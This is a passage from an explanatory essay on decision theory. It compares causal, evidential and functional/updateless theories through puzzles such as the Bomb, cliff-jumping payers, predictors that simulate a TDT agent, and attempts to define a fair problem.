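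His commenters replied that choices often flip like this. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, you will eventually switch to the other. That explains the suddenness, but unlike with hotel prices, nobody knows how to measure the extent to which an examiner is running your calculation. The commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denied that the answer flips at all, because the lesion comes before the decision in both versions.

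MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same calculation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine gives the negative of each answer. If it means the opposite there, both machines do the same sums. So whether the predictor ran your calculation may depend on how someone chooses to interpret her simulation.

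Armstrong thinks this example is harmless, since one can translate between the two calculators. A simulation that answers in French is still a simulation of you. But translation may be too easy. MacAskill points out that under some scheme of interpretation, part of the American economy might be running your calculation, so you would have to imagine the economy changing with your choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must not allow this, and he counts it among the main obstacles to finding one.

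### A standard for acts and a procedure worth adopting

In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you'll win more games by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing out your queen too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill uses this example to separate a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging an act, from a *decision procedure*, a way of choosing. A utilitarian may think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people will produce more of it if they follow simple rules such as "almost never lie".

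CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then calling an act rational if it fits that procedure. If so, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT. He also doesn't think FDT would be the best procedure, because nobody could do the calculations for FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, and which procedure works best depends on what the world is like.

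Yudkowsky and Soares asked which decision theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that if she might have a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. But as a commenter pointed out, no decision theory will change whether she has the gene. MacAskill's hope makes sense only as a hope for good news, so it gives him no reason to teach her EDT.

He proposes applying CDT to everything one might want to evaluate, including acts, rules and kinds of person, and calls this Global CDT. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people can often tell what kind of person they are dealing with. He would say much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

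People who accept CDT as the standard for judging acts therefore needn't want to build agents who follow it. MacAskill is glad he doesn't follow CDT, and he thinks a good procedure for an artificial agent would be much messier than any of these theories. In an online discussion, another person sympathetic to CDT said he wouldn't build AI systems that always choose as CDT recommends, and he didn't think the few others he knew who favoured CDT would either.

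Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In the earlier game against a copy, suppose a player values her copy's winnings as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 4 to her instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if it defects, so a CDT agent cooperates. Likewise, the woman whose letters were stolen would refuse to pay under CDT if the hurt to her pride from giving in would be worse for her than losing $90,000. Schwarz admits that an agent with such values would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

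Neither Global CDT nor FDT keeps every agent away from the bomb. By CDT's standard, someone who builds an agent before the predictor makes the forecast should build one that takes the left box, since this saves nearly $100 at an average cost of a trillionth of a dollar. If the agent then has the bad luck to see a bomb, it still takes the left box and burns. A defender of Global CDT calls that an irrational act by an agent it was rational to build, while a defender of FDT calls the act rational. Their advice would differ only for an agent that had no such builder, or whose builder came along after the forecast.

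Demski doesn't accept that both verdicts can stand. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. CDT can't meet this demand because it isn't reflectively consistent. A defender of CDT can reply that utilitarianism has the same problem, since some people do more good when they don't think like utilitarians, and few philosophers think this refutes it. In the Bomb, any standard for acts must either recommend an act that the agent knows will make things worse for her, or reject that act but recommend becoming someone who would perform it.

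### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Bentham's Bulldog knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) aims to make FDT's advice easier to accept by no longer describing it as advice about rational choice. Almost everyone agrees that committing yourself in advance can be useful, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study what this general commitment covers.

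Schmied applies this to a version of the Bomb in which the right box covers your living room in glitter. His character would much rather clean up the glitter and live. But her earlier self would have accepted one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to avoid hours of cleaning, and she has built her life around staying true to that self. She weeps, rages at the predictor and takes the left box. She doesn't claim that this is good for her. Schmied thinks people can commit themselves in this way, as they do on a small scale when they resolve to get up early.

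One advantage of his proposal is that a defender of CDT can accept it without believing that anyone controls a forecast made long ago, or that people in unrealised situations still count. It also treats whether to keep to an earlier plan and what depends on a choice as separate questions. And it covers a case that Schmied thinks Global CDT misses. In counterfactual mugging, someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has no reason to care about heads, even when choosing what kind of person to be. But if they had already made the general commitment, they would pay.

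But as the example of the Friday and Monday predictors showed, a CDT agent has reason to change her rule only for forecasts made afterwards. If MacAskill's long-dead predictor ran her simulation before you committed yourself, then by CDT's standard your new rule should not have covered the Bomb. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in reply to Schmied: a CDT agent who commits herself this way doesn't become an FDT agent and will lose to those who committed earlier. Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of real people, but the predictor in the Bomb has already made such a prediction about you.

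The proposal also gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to take the left box, and it gives someone who made it but can still break it only a weak reason. Several of Schmied's readers said they would break it. One accepted that this would mean cleaning up glitter in some very contrived situations, and said he couldn't commit himself that firmly. The commitment holds only if the agent can't break it or cares more about loyalty to her past self than about her life. If she cares more about loyalty, she is much like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, and a CDT agent with her values would take the left box too.

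Wei Dai objected to the concession. He thinks finding out what "rational" means matters more than making the theories' advice palatable. Until we have ruled out a theory on which we can simply do what is rational at all times, he doesn't want to say that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied partly agrees. He offers the commitment reading to help the two sides talk, but he doesn't think it ultimately succeeds, because anyone arguing that the left box is the correct choice will have to say whether the situations in which it would have been empty are in some sense real.

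## Cliff-jumping rules: when someone rewards the rule itself

MacAskill and Schwarz object to judging a decision rule by how well its followers do on average. Another objection accepts that test and uses it against TDT and UDT. If a rule is good because its followers end up richer, then "jump off every cliff" is a good rule wherever someone pays people enough for having it. A person who follows that rule can make a fortune there while a UDT agent gets nothing.

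The cliff is only an illustration, and nobody recommends the rule. Suppose each jump costs $1,000 in injuries and the prize is $1,000,000. How well a UDT agent does depends on what the payer is paying for.

### Three payers

The first payer gives the prize to anyone who would jump, for any reason. A UDT agent who knows this sees that a policy of jumping is worth $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000 and a policy of staying put is worth nothing, so she jumps and does exactly as well as the cliff-jumper. A CDT agent also jumps if the payer hands over the money afterwards. If he pays in advance, based on a forecast, her situation is like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. She won't injure herself for money she already has or has already missed, so the payer forecasts that she will stay put and gives her nothing.

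The second payer gives the prize only to people who jump without weighing the consequences. A UDT agent has weighed them by the time she reaches an answer, so jumping would injure her and win no prize. She therefore doesn't jump and gets nothing, while the cliff-jumper nets $999,000.

The third payer keeps quiet. He gives the prize to people who would jump without having heard of any prize, and he reveals himself only afterwards. His cliff looks like any other, so a UDT agent needs one policy for every cliff where nobody has mentioned a prize. If a fraction f of those cliffs have such a payer, jumping is worth on average

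1,000,000f − 1,000

per cliff. She therefore jumps only if more than one cliff in 1,000 has such a payer. At one in 10,000, jumping would bring in $100 per cliff on average and cost $1,000, so she stays put and avoids an average loss of $900. But at the one cliff where the payer is waiting, she misses the prize.

| | UDT agent | Cliff-jumper |
|---|---|---|
| **First payer: anyone who would jump** | $999,000 | $999,000 |
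| **Second payer: only those who jump without weighing consequences** | $0 | $999,000 |
| **Third payer, at his own cliff** | $0 | $999,000 |
| **Third payer, averaged over all cliffs, if he is at one in 10,000** | $0 | −$900 |

The third payer is no objection to UDT, because he is much like a lottery. Yudkowsky remarks that somebody wins the lottery every week, but that buying the ticket was still irrational. A winner who spends more of his winnings on further tickets is more likely to end up with a loss. Yudkowsky counts a poor result against an agent's rationality only if she does worse systematically and can foresee it. Over 10,000 cliffs, the cliff-jumper collects one prize and suffers $10,000,000 worth of injuries. If such payers were really at one cliff in 500, he would gain an average of $1,000 per cliff. A UDT agent who still believed they were at one in 10,000 would get nothing,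 because of her mistaken beliefs rather than a fault in her decision rule.

People who jump can also do well when nobody rewards them for it. Yudkowsky describes a problem from Weiner (2004) in which your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots, usually without knowing it. Robots always try to rescue people, and rockets in their heels fire when a rescue requires them. All the robots jump into the shaft, but almost no humans do. If robots are common enough, most people who jump come out unharmed, and an EDT agent would treat her own decision to jump as evidence that she has rockets. But jumping doesn't give a human rockets, just as abstaining from gum doesn't give anyone better genes.

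The critique therefore depends on the second payer. A UDT agent knows beforehand that she will do worse with him every time, and neither luck nor false beliefs is the reason. His game is rule-dependent, while the first and third payers' games are decision-determined because those payers look only at what people would do.

### The alphabetical chooser and the hated theory

Yudkowsky had himself considered payers of the second kind, such as the superintelligence in the Alphabetical Box. In a milder version, an opaque box A holds $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor believes that you will choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically do reliably better than people who maximise expected value. His earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has a being who rewards people for describing their options in English and taking the alphabetically *last* one. Anybody who takes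 the same option for a different reason gets no reward.

The second payer at least requires people to jump, but the predictor who leaves the closed box empty for every follower of theory Q ignores what people choose. If he fills the box for everyone else, followers of Q get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. A follower of Q can't do better by choosing differently, and neither can a UDT agent at the second payer's cliff.

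Yudkowsky's essay separates these cases from Newcomb's problem with a test. You shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone if the only thing you envy about them is their choice. A two-boxer fails this test, because she would have been rich if she had been someone who takes one box, however she reached that decision. A UDT agent at the second payer's cliff passes, because the same jump would have cost her $1,000, so she has no reason to envy the cliff-jumper's choice. She envies his thoughtlessness, which is more like envying someone's genes, and Yudkowsky allows that.

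Cliffs appear in the same essay, but there the jumpers lose. Yudkowsky is answering people who say that one-boxers had an unfair advantage. He suggests that one might as well say that people who refuse to jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who jump. He thinks anyone who argues like this has redefined winning as conforming to an approved way of thinking.

That remark is awkward for a UDT agent who calls the second payer unfair. The essay recommends looking at which agents leave with the most money and working out from them what is reasonable. At the second payer's cliff, those agents are the ones who didn't think. Yudkowsky also writes that every rule can be given up "except the rule of winning", and that principle alone gives no reason to disregard this cliff. His envy test and his 2010 paper's restriction to decision-determined problems do give reasons, but both qualify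 the essay's original advice.

*Third-person counterfactuals* describes a related mismatch in a version of UDT called modal UDT. Such an agent decides by asking what would follow if her own calculation came out differently. The theorem that she chooses optimally instead compares how she does with how a different agent would have done in her place. These comparisons give different results at the second payer's cliff, where no other choice would have helped her but a different agent did do better.

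### Can such payers be ignored?

Yudkowsky argues that such payers shouldn't count against a decision rule, because they can be invented against any theory. One payer could reward cliff-jumpers, but another could reward only UDT agents, or fine people for jumping without thinking. He imagines the outrage if a respected theorist tried to prove theory Q superior with a table of payoffs that gave $1,000,000 to Q-theorists and $1,000 to causal decision theorists. He says we don't pay rational agents "just for showing up", but expect them to work out which choice is best.

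His other reason is that the crude rule does badly everywhere else. Alphabetical choosers succeed only in problems that someone has designed for them. An expected-value maximiser can succeed in many of those too, because she can work out that the alphabetically first option is best and take it. She fails only if the payer also cares how she reached her choice. The cliff-jumper loses $1,000 at every cliff without a payer.

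This second reason depends on how common the payers are. A commenter on *Decision Theory FAQ* imagined a world with many predictors who give $1,000 to everyone who subscribes to decision theory A and nothing to anyone else, and where subscribing to A otherwise costs at most $100. If it costs the full $100 in each ordinary problem, followers of A come out ahead when more than one problem in eleven involves such a predictor. The cliff-jumper comes out ahead when the second payer is at more than one cliff in 1,000. If the payer were at one cliff in 500, the cliff-jumper would gain an average of $1,000 per cliff, while a UDT agent would gain nothing, even if she knew exactly how common these payers were.

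A defender of UDT can answer that we have no more reason to expect people who reward thoughtless jumping than people who punish it. If both are equally common and the prizes and fines are the same size, they cancel out, and the cliff-jumper is left with his injuries. This reasoning seems sensible when we have no evidence for either kind of person. The answer fails if some ways of deciding are rewarded more often than they are punished.

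### Predictors who find some people easier to read

In *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Chris Leong accepts that TDT and its relatives handle a wider class of problems than CDT, but asks what they give up in exchange. The usual objection to cases where a predictor punishes agents for using a particular theory is that they are unfair. Leong answers that the universe is often unfair, and that how an agent decides can also affect her results in less contrived situations.

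Leong's main example is an imperfect predictor, which he thinks we are far more likely to meet than a perfect one. It is convenient to assume that such a predictor is perfect a certain percentage of the time and guesses at random otherwise, but he thinks this is usually unrealistic, because a real predictor won't predict every kind of agent equally well. Even someone who knew an artificial agent's source code probably wouldn't know exactly what it had observed.

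This matters even with the first payer, who doesn't care why anyone jumps. Suppose he pays people in advance if he expects them to jump. He always recognises a cliff-jumper, but he is right about UDT agents only 60% of the time, whether or not they would jump. A UDT agent who would jump then averages 0.6 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $599,000. If she would stay put, she averages $400,000, because he pays her by mistake 40% of the time. So she jumps, as the cliff-jumper does, but averages $400,000 less.

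The payer in this example would like to pay every jumper, including those who follow UDT, but he can't identify them all. Gloria's guarantee still fails, because it requires each way of choosing to have the same expected payoff for everyone. Yudkowsky conceded something similar about Parfit's hitchhiker, where some people blush more easily than others. When he defended using that story against CDT, he asked, "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?", and Leong can ask a defender of TDT the same question.

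Leong adds that being easy to predict can itself bring rewards. He can imagine agents who want to eliminate anyone they can't predict. An agent who reasons at length about every choice might then do worse than one with a short fixed rule, even if her choices were better. Being hard to predict helps in other situations, such as taking a penalty kick, but nothing guarantees that the two effects cancel out.

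A commenter replied that a logically updateless agent can make herself predictable when that is worthwhile, by committing to a policy early in her reasoning, as in Demski's policy selection. If the first payer then predicted her correctly 99% of the time, she would average $989,000, only $10,000 less than the cliff-jumper. The drawback is that she commits before she has thought very much. Committing early also wouldn't satisfy the second payer, who objects to her weighing consequences at all.

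Leong's doubt supports simple rules better than it supports harmful ones. Someone who never jumps off cliffs is as easy to predict as someone who always does, and doesn't get hurt, so predictability alone is no reason to become a cliff-jumper. It does mean that the best rule to have might depend on more than how well one chooses, which is all that Leong concludes. He offers his doubts as thoughts for further investigation and allows that TDT may be the right approach.

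### Rewards for being irrational

One can also accept that the cliff-jumper gets rich but deny that this has any bearing on whether jumping is rational. The philosopher Richard Chappell takes this view in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He argues that a reward for having a disposition doesn't make it reasonable to do what the disposition leads you to do. Similarly, if someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the sky was green, you might do well to believe it, but the belief would still be false.

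This is close to what most decision theorists already think. Schwarz calls it standard lore that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. One of his examples is a blackmail victim who would be better off if he were known to be irrational enough to refuse to pay. On the standard view, he should still pay once someone has threatened him.

A defender of UDT will probably welcome Chappell's argument in the case of the second payer's cliff, because it explains why losing to a cliff-jumper there doesn't count against UDT. But two-boxers use the same argument against one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who accepts the argument in one case but not the other has to explain how the cases differ.

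She can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice, which people can reach by reasoning well, while the second payer rewards people for not reasoning. The difference is real, but a two-boxer may not think it is the relevant one. By the time the two-boxer faces the boxes, she can't get the million by choosing differently, just as a UDT agent at the cliff can't get the second payer's prize by jumping. To a two-boxer, a first payer who pays in advance is like the second payer, because in both cases the jump itself brings only injuries.

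Chappell's argument shows that being richer isn't enough to establish good reasoning, but it leaves open which rewards count as evidence of it. Defenders of UDT already need that conclusion to dismiss the cliff-jumper. They can still argue from one-boxers' wealth that taking one box is rational, but only by relying on their distinction between rewarding choices and rewarding ways of choosing. CDT's defenders are entitled to ask for a reason to accept that distinction, since one-boxers' wealth doesn't justify it.

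### Adopting the crude rule in time to collect

A UDT agent who hears about the second payer early enough may still get the prize. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Alphabetical Box, where an agent who can edit her own source code keeps her rule of choosing the act with the best expected consequences but adds an exception. If she faces a choice between two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109, she will take the one whose label comes first alphabetically, without calculating the consequences.

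An agent who knows the date of the second payer's cliff could add a similar exception and net $999,000. Over a series of cliffs, she would do better than the cliff-jumper. Suppose the payer is at one of 1,000 cliffs and each jump causes $1,000 in injuries. The cliff-jumper jumps at every cliff, so he wins $1,000,000 and loses the same amount through injuries. If the agent knows which cliff has the payer, she jumps once and keeps $999,000. If she knows only that it is one of the first 100, she can make herself jump at all of those and net $900,000.

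This works only if the payer doesn't mind how she acquired the exception. Yudkowsky stipulates that the superintelligence accepts the edited code. A payer who rewarded only people who had never weighed consequences would give her nothing. The opponent who yields only to programs that have always demanded $9 is a similar case.

An ordinary commitment isn't enough, either. A contract with a large penalty for paying would work against the blackmailer in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, because he cares only about whether you will pay. But at the second payer's cliff, a contract with a penalty for not jumping would just give the agent another consequence to weigh. She has to change how she thinks, and Yudkowsky suspects that humans couldn't do this, because we can't stop ourselves from considering the consequences of our actions.

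She must also be willing to change how she thinks. An agent who valued his way of thinking above any prize would turn down the second payer's million. Similarly, according to Yudkowsky, Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

The timing of the payer's decision matters more to a CDT agent than to a UDT agent. Suppose the payer forecasts on Friday how each person will decide at the cliff, and the agent first hears of him on Saturday. A CDT agent sees no point in changing her rule, because the change can't affect Friday's forecast and would make her jump. A UDT agent has a policy of adopting the exception whenever she gets such a warning. A good forecaster would have foreseen the warning, the change and the thoughtless jump, so she gets the prize. But if the payer looked only at the rule she was using on Friday, neither agent can win the prize by changing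 her rule on Saturday.

A UDT agent may want to change her rule, even though Demski and colleagues proved that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. Their proof assumes that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, but the second payer also looks at her reasoning. Yudkowsky would think poorly of a rule that made you refuse to change when a superintelligence threatened to wipe out your species unless you started choosing options alphabetically.

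The cliff-jumper can't adapt in this way. If someone offers $1,000,000 to everyone who stays away from the edge, a UDT agent stays away and collects the money, but the cliff-jumper jumps even with a year's warning.

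## When the prize depends on a simulated timeless agent

A defender of TDT can call a game unfair if it rewards only people who jump without thinking, because the reward depends on how they decide. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post from 2012, describes two games in which TDT agents leave with less money than CDT agents, even though the predictor never checks how a visitor decides and pays her only for the boxes she takes.

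### One simulation for every visitor

The first game is a variant of Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The predictor, who has always been truthful, says that before you came in she simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both. She doesn't tell you which happened.

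A TDT visitor knows that the simulated agent ran the same calculation she is running. If the calculation returns "both boxes", the simulated agent also took both, and she gets $1,000. If it returns "closed box only", the closed box is full, and she takes it alone and gets $1,000,000.

A CDT visitor takes both boxes, as she would in Newcomb's problem, where doing so would cost her the million. Here the prize depends on the simulated TDT agent's choice instead of hers. That agent left the thousand, so the closed box is full and the CDT visitor gets $1,001,000. An EDT visitor can also work out that the closed box is full, so her own choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and she takes both boxes too.

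The gap can be much wider than $1,000. If the open box holds $999,999, a TDT visitor still takes only the closed one and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT visitor takes both and gets $1,999,999.

The results depend on whom the predictor simulates:

| Simulated agent | TDT visitor | CDT visitor |
|---|---|---|
| **The visitor herself, as in Newcomb's problem** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **A TDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
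| **A CDT agent** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the bottom row, the simulated agent took both boxes, so the closed box is empty for everyone, and a TDT visitor who knows this also takes both. A CDT visitor gets the million only when a TDT agent has given up $1,000 to have it put there.

(One commenter claimed that the TDT agent really wins $2,000,000, because her simulated double gets a million as well. But the predictor can end the simulation as soon as the double has chosen.)

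### A prize in the least likely box

The second game has ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and a visitor may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent playing this game many times and put the prize in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the lowest-numbered one.

Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities with which a TDT agent takes each box. The prize is in the box with the smallest probability, so a TDT visitor wins with probability

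min(p₁, …, p₁₀) ≤ 1/10

because ten numbers that add up to 1 can't all be larger than 1/10. The best she can do is take each box with probability 1/10. The predictor then finds a ten-way tie and puts the prize in box 1. The TDT visitor wins one time in ten and averages $100,000. Any other visitor can follow the same reasoning, take box 1 and win every time. With 1,000 boxes, a TDT visitor would average only $1,000, and the others would still get the million.

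Choosing at random is sensible against anyone trying to guess your choice, such as a thief guessing the combination of your safe. This game is unusual in its rule for ties, which lets everyone except the TDT agent profit from her randomness. If the predictor broke ties by lottery, nobody could have more than a one-in-ten chance of winning.

A commenter suggested having the predictor estimate the probabilities by counting how often the simulated agent took each box. The counts would hardly ever tie exactly, so the prize could be in any box. The post's author replied that the predictor could find the probabilities by analysing the agent's code, or could treat boxes as tied if their counts didn't differ significantly after a billion runs.

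### Alice and Bob

A TDT visitor could take both boxes in the Newcomb variant if she knew that the simulated agent's choice didn't depend on hers. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a comment giving the program's name. The predictor announces that she simulated Alice. Alice has to leave the $1,000. Bob sees that the simulated program has a different name and, unlike him, was facing a simulation of itself, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

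Bob might then treat Alice as a stranger in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, and TDT agents would end up cooperating only with exact duplicates, as CliqueBot does. The commenter thinks they can avoid this because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program that differs from their own only in its name. Their situations therefore match, and both should cooperate.

This trick fails if the predictor says only that the simulated program followed TDT. Alice and Bob must then each consider that the program might have been their own, so both leave the $1,000. Even when the predictor says whose program it simulated, Alice does worse than everyone else.

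A similar trick can help in the ten-box game. Suppose half of all TDT agents always take box 1 and the other half box 2. If the predictor simulates just one agent, she puts the prize in box 2 when that agent is from the first half and in box 1 when it is from the second. A TDT visitor therefore wins half the time, and a CDT visitor who doesn't know which kind of agent was simulated can't do better. But if the predictor simulates many agents of both kinds, she puts the prize in box 3, which no TDT agent ever takes.

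### Are these games rule-dependent?

The proof that nobody can beat Gloria does not cover these games, though they seem decision-determined because the predictor pays any two visitors the same if they take the same boxes. The proof assumes that f(d), the expected payoff of deciding in way d, is the same function for everyone. This holds in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examines each visitor separately and anyone who would take both boxes gets $1,000. In the variant, f("both boxes") is $1,001,000 for a CDT visitor but $1,000 for a TDT visitor, because if a TDT visitor's calculation returned "both boxes", the simulated agent would have taken both too.

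A CDT agent won't accept the figure of $1,000. She considers the problem action-determined, since the money is already in the box and anyone who takes both boxes gets all of it. A TDT agent can reply that the contents depend on an agent's decision only if that agent uses TDT. The game is therefore rule-dependent on the TDT agent's account of what depends on a decision, even though the predictor never checks anyone's rule. One commenter thought the problem was a disguised version of one in which a payer rewards people for choosing alphabetically.

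That answer doesn't cover a version in which the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. A visitor who follows either theory has these average winnings.

| | The other theory's followers leave the $1,000 | The other theory's followers take both |
|---|---|---|
| **Your theory's followers leave the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Your theory's followers take both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

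TDT agents leave the $1,000 and CDT agents take both boxes, so TDT agents average $500,000 and CDT agents $501,000. Yet each theory's agents would average $499,000 more by leaving the $1,000 than by taking it, whatever the other theory's agents do. If CDT agents left it too, everyone would get $1,000,000. By taking both boxes, they reduce their own average by $499,000 and the TDT agents' average by $500,000. One commenter said that CDT makes a stupid mistake here but happens to lose less by it than TDT does.

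A TDT agent can therefore end up with less money than a CDT agent even though it had no better choice. But Rachel made the same excuse for herself, so relying on it makes it harder for a TDT agent to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich.

### Attempts to define a fair problem

Defenders of TDT would like a definition of fairness that admits Newcomb's problem and excludes the two simulated-agent games. The definition by Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't exclude the games, since a visitor's outcome in both depends only on what she does there. The classes that Arbital gives for TDT and UDT don't exclude them either. They require "my payoff" to depend on "my behavior", which it does for each visitor, but they don't require it to depend in the same way for everyone.

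Under a more formal definition, a problem is fair if one can prove that any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. This definition is precise, but both games also satisfy it.

Another suggestion is to ban predictors from simulating a particular theory rather than the visitor, but it is hard to recognise when a predictor has done so. She might draw a program at random from a large collection in which most happen to follow TDT, without mentioning TDT. Or her own calculations might amount to simulating a TDT agent without anyone noticing.

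A commenter proposed a test of whether a problem is fair, using a coin whose result the predictor can foresee. A problem is fair if picking an option by tossing this coin would bring you the same payoff as reaching that option by your usual reasoning. Newcomb's problem passes, but the Newcomb variant fails, at least by a TDT agent's reckoning, because she would get $1,001,000 if a coin toss made her take both boxes and $1,000 if she reasoned her way to the same choice. The commenter soon noticed that the test also wrongly excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, one of the cases on which TDT is supposed to do best. There, a TDT agent who defected because of a coin could get 3, while one who reasoned her way to defecting would get 1.

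About a decade later, a LessWrong user called orthonormal looked for a definition, found none, and listed what a good one should do. It should admit:

- Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor is perfect or makes random errors 1% of the time
- a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players respond to what each would do in this game and in other fair games

The second item is included for programs like PrudentBot, which defects against any player that would cooperate with an unconditional defector. Yudkowsky and Soares' definition seems to exclude PrudentBot, because the program rewards players for what they would do in a game they aren't playing.

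The definition should exclude:

- a predictor who fills the box for people who consciously endorse taking one box, even if they misunderstand the instructions and take both
- a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who responds to what you would do in an unfair game

For example, one program might cooperate only with blue-eyed players, and another only with players who would cooperate with the first. The second program never checks eye color, but it still carries the first program's bias into its own games.

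Orthonormal's own definition of fairness starts with environments that turn a list of acts into a list of payoffs. A fair agent bases its choice only on its probabilities for what happens when fair agents act in such environments, and a fair problem is one where all the other players are fair agents. The definition of a fair agent is therefore circular. Ranking agents and letting each consider only simpler ones could avoid this, but orthonormal feared that it would exclude interesting cases. A programmer could also hide a prejudice about eye colour in the way an agent estimates probabilities. And if a simulated TDT agent counts as a fair agent, the definition still seems to count the Newcomb variant as fair.

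None of these attempts has succeeded. The Newcomb variant is hard to exclude because it closely resembles playing against a copy. In both cases, a TDT agent's payoff depends on what another instance of her calculation returns, and a CDT agent can profit if that other instance acts as though it were facing a TDT agent.

### A losing problem for every theory

*How can we compare decision theories?*, an earlier LessWrong post, starts from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where no strategy is best against every opponent. A strategy that ever cooperates could have done better against someone who always defects, and a strategy that begins by defecting could have done better against someone who cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

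The post suggests a similar argument about decision theories. If theories A and B differ, there must be some problem in which their followers act differently. A predictor can then put $1,000,000 in an envelope for anyone who would have acted like the B-follower in that problem, and leave it empty for everyone else. A second envelope always holds $1,000, and you may take only one envelope. The B-follower gets $1,000,000 and the A-follower gets $1,000.

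This argument is weaker than it looks, because the predictor pays for behaviour in a different problem. An updateless agent can also take the envelopes into account in advance. Suppose acting like the A-follower is worth $100 more in the original problem. B-followers receive $999,000 more in the envelope problem, so an updateless agent should act like the B-follower if that problem is more than about one ten-thousandth as common as the original. If it is rarer, encountering it is bad luck, as is meeting the payer who keeps quiet about his prize.

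The simulated-agent games suggest an argument that doesn't need a second problem. It works against any theory X that gives a definite answer.

1. Offer visitors two buttons, and work out which button an X-follower would press in this very game.
2. Pay $1,000 to anyone who presses that button and $1,000,000 to anyone who presses the other.
3. An X-follower presses the button that X-followers press, so she gets $1,000.
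4. Somebody with a different rule, even one as crude as "always press the left button" or "always press the right button", presses the other one and gets $1,000,000.
5. Anyone who presses the same button gets the same money, so the game meets the formal definition of fairness.

If X-followers choose at random, the predictor can use the ten-box game instead. An X-follower then wins at most one time in ten, while a visitor who follows another rule can win every time if she can work out where the prize is.

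Unlike the proof about the program that always demands $9, this argument doesn't rely on two identical agents having to share $10.

A proof in provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, shows that the instructions are coherent for one family of theories. They might seem incoherent because the predictor has to know what an X-follower does in a game that is itself defined by what an X-follower does. But followers of these theories reason about the game by looking for proofs instead of running it, so each of them has a definite choice that the predictor can use.

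The commenters compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of axioms that a computer could list leaves some arithmetical truth unproved, and adding that truth as an axiom still leaves another unproved. Similarly, if you add an exception to X for the game it loses, the amended theory will lose a different game.

### Being best at something narrower

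A theory can still be best on a stated class of problems. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves such a claim for modal UDT, the version of UDT whose agents decide by searching for proofs. On any problem that is provably fair in the formal sense, a modal UDT agent does at least as well as an agent following a given rival theory, provided that the UDT agent's axioms can prove what the rival would choose and what payoff the rival would get.

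This is consistent with the argument about the two buttons. An agent loses the game built against her if her axioms are too weak to prove what her rival would do in it. With strong enough axioms she can prove it and win, but somebody could build another game against her. So the rival has an advantage because she can work out something that the loser can't. This is much like Agent Simulates Predictor, although there the agent with more computing power did badly.

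The class is also narrower than its name suggests. The theorem doesn't extend to some very simple problems in which a predictor forecasts the agent's act, even though people originally wanted UDT for those problems.

A theory can also be best on the mix of problems that someone expects to meet. To compare theories this way, one multiplies each theory's average payoff in each problem by how often the problem comes up, and adds the results. With a perfect predictor, a TDT agent gets $999,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, but $1,000 less in the Newcomb variant and an average of $900,000 less in the ten-box game. On a mix of only Newcomb's problem and the variant, she does better overall unless the variant is at least 999 times as common, while on a mix of only Newcomb's problem and the ten-box game, she does worse once there are more than 111 ten-box games for every 100 Newcomb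 problems.

Nobody knows these frequencies. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* wanted the theory that does best on the problems we will actually face. Another replied that any list of probabilities will change as we learn more, so the ranking of theories may change too.

The mix may also depend on which theories people adopt. If most people used TDT, anyone trying to predict a typical visitor would have reason to simulate a TDT agent, and games like the ten-box one might become more common. A commenter makes a similar point about paper, scissors, stone. If an opponent has played paper 35 times in 100, scissors 33 and stone 32, the best reply is scissors, but only until the opponent notices and starts playing stone.

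Still, one commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought it more useful to ask which problems we and our artificial agents will face than to try to define fairness. He argued that, because we may know much more about this later, we should make sure that we and our agents can keep reasoning about the question rather than fix a formal decision theory now.
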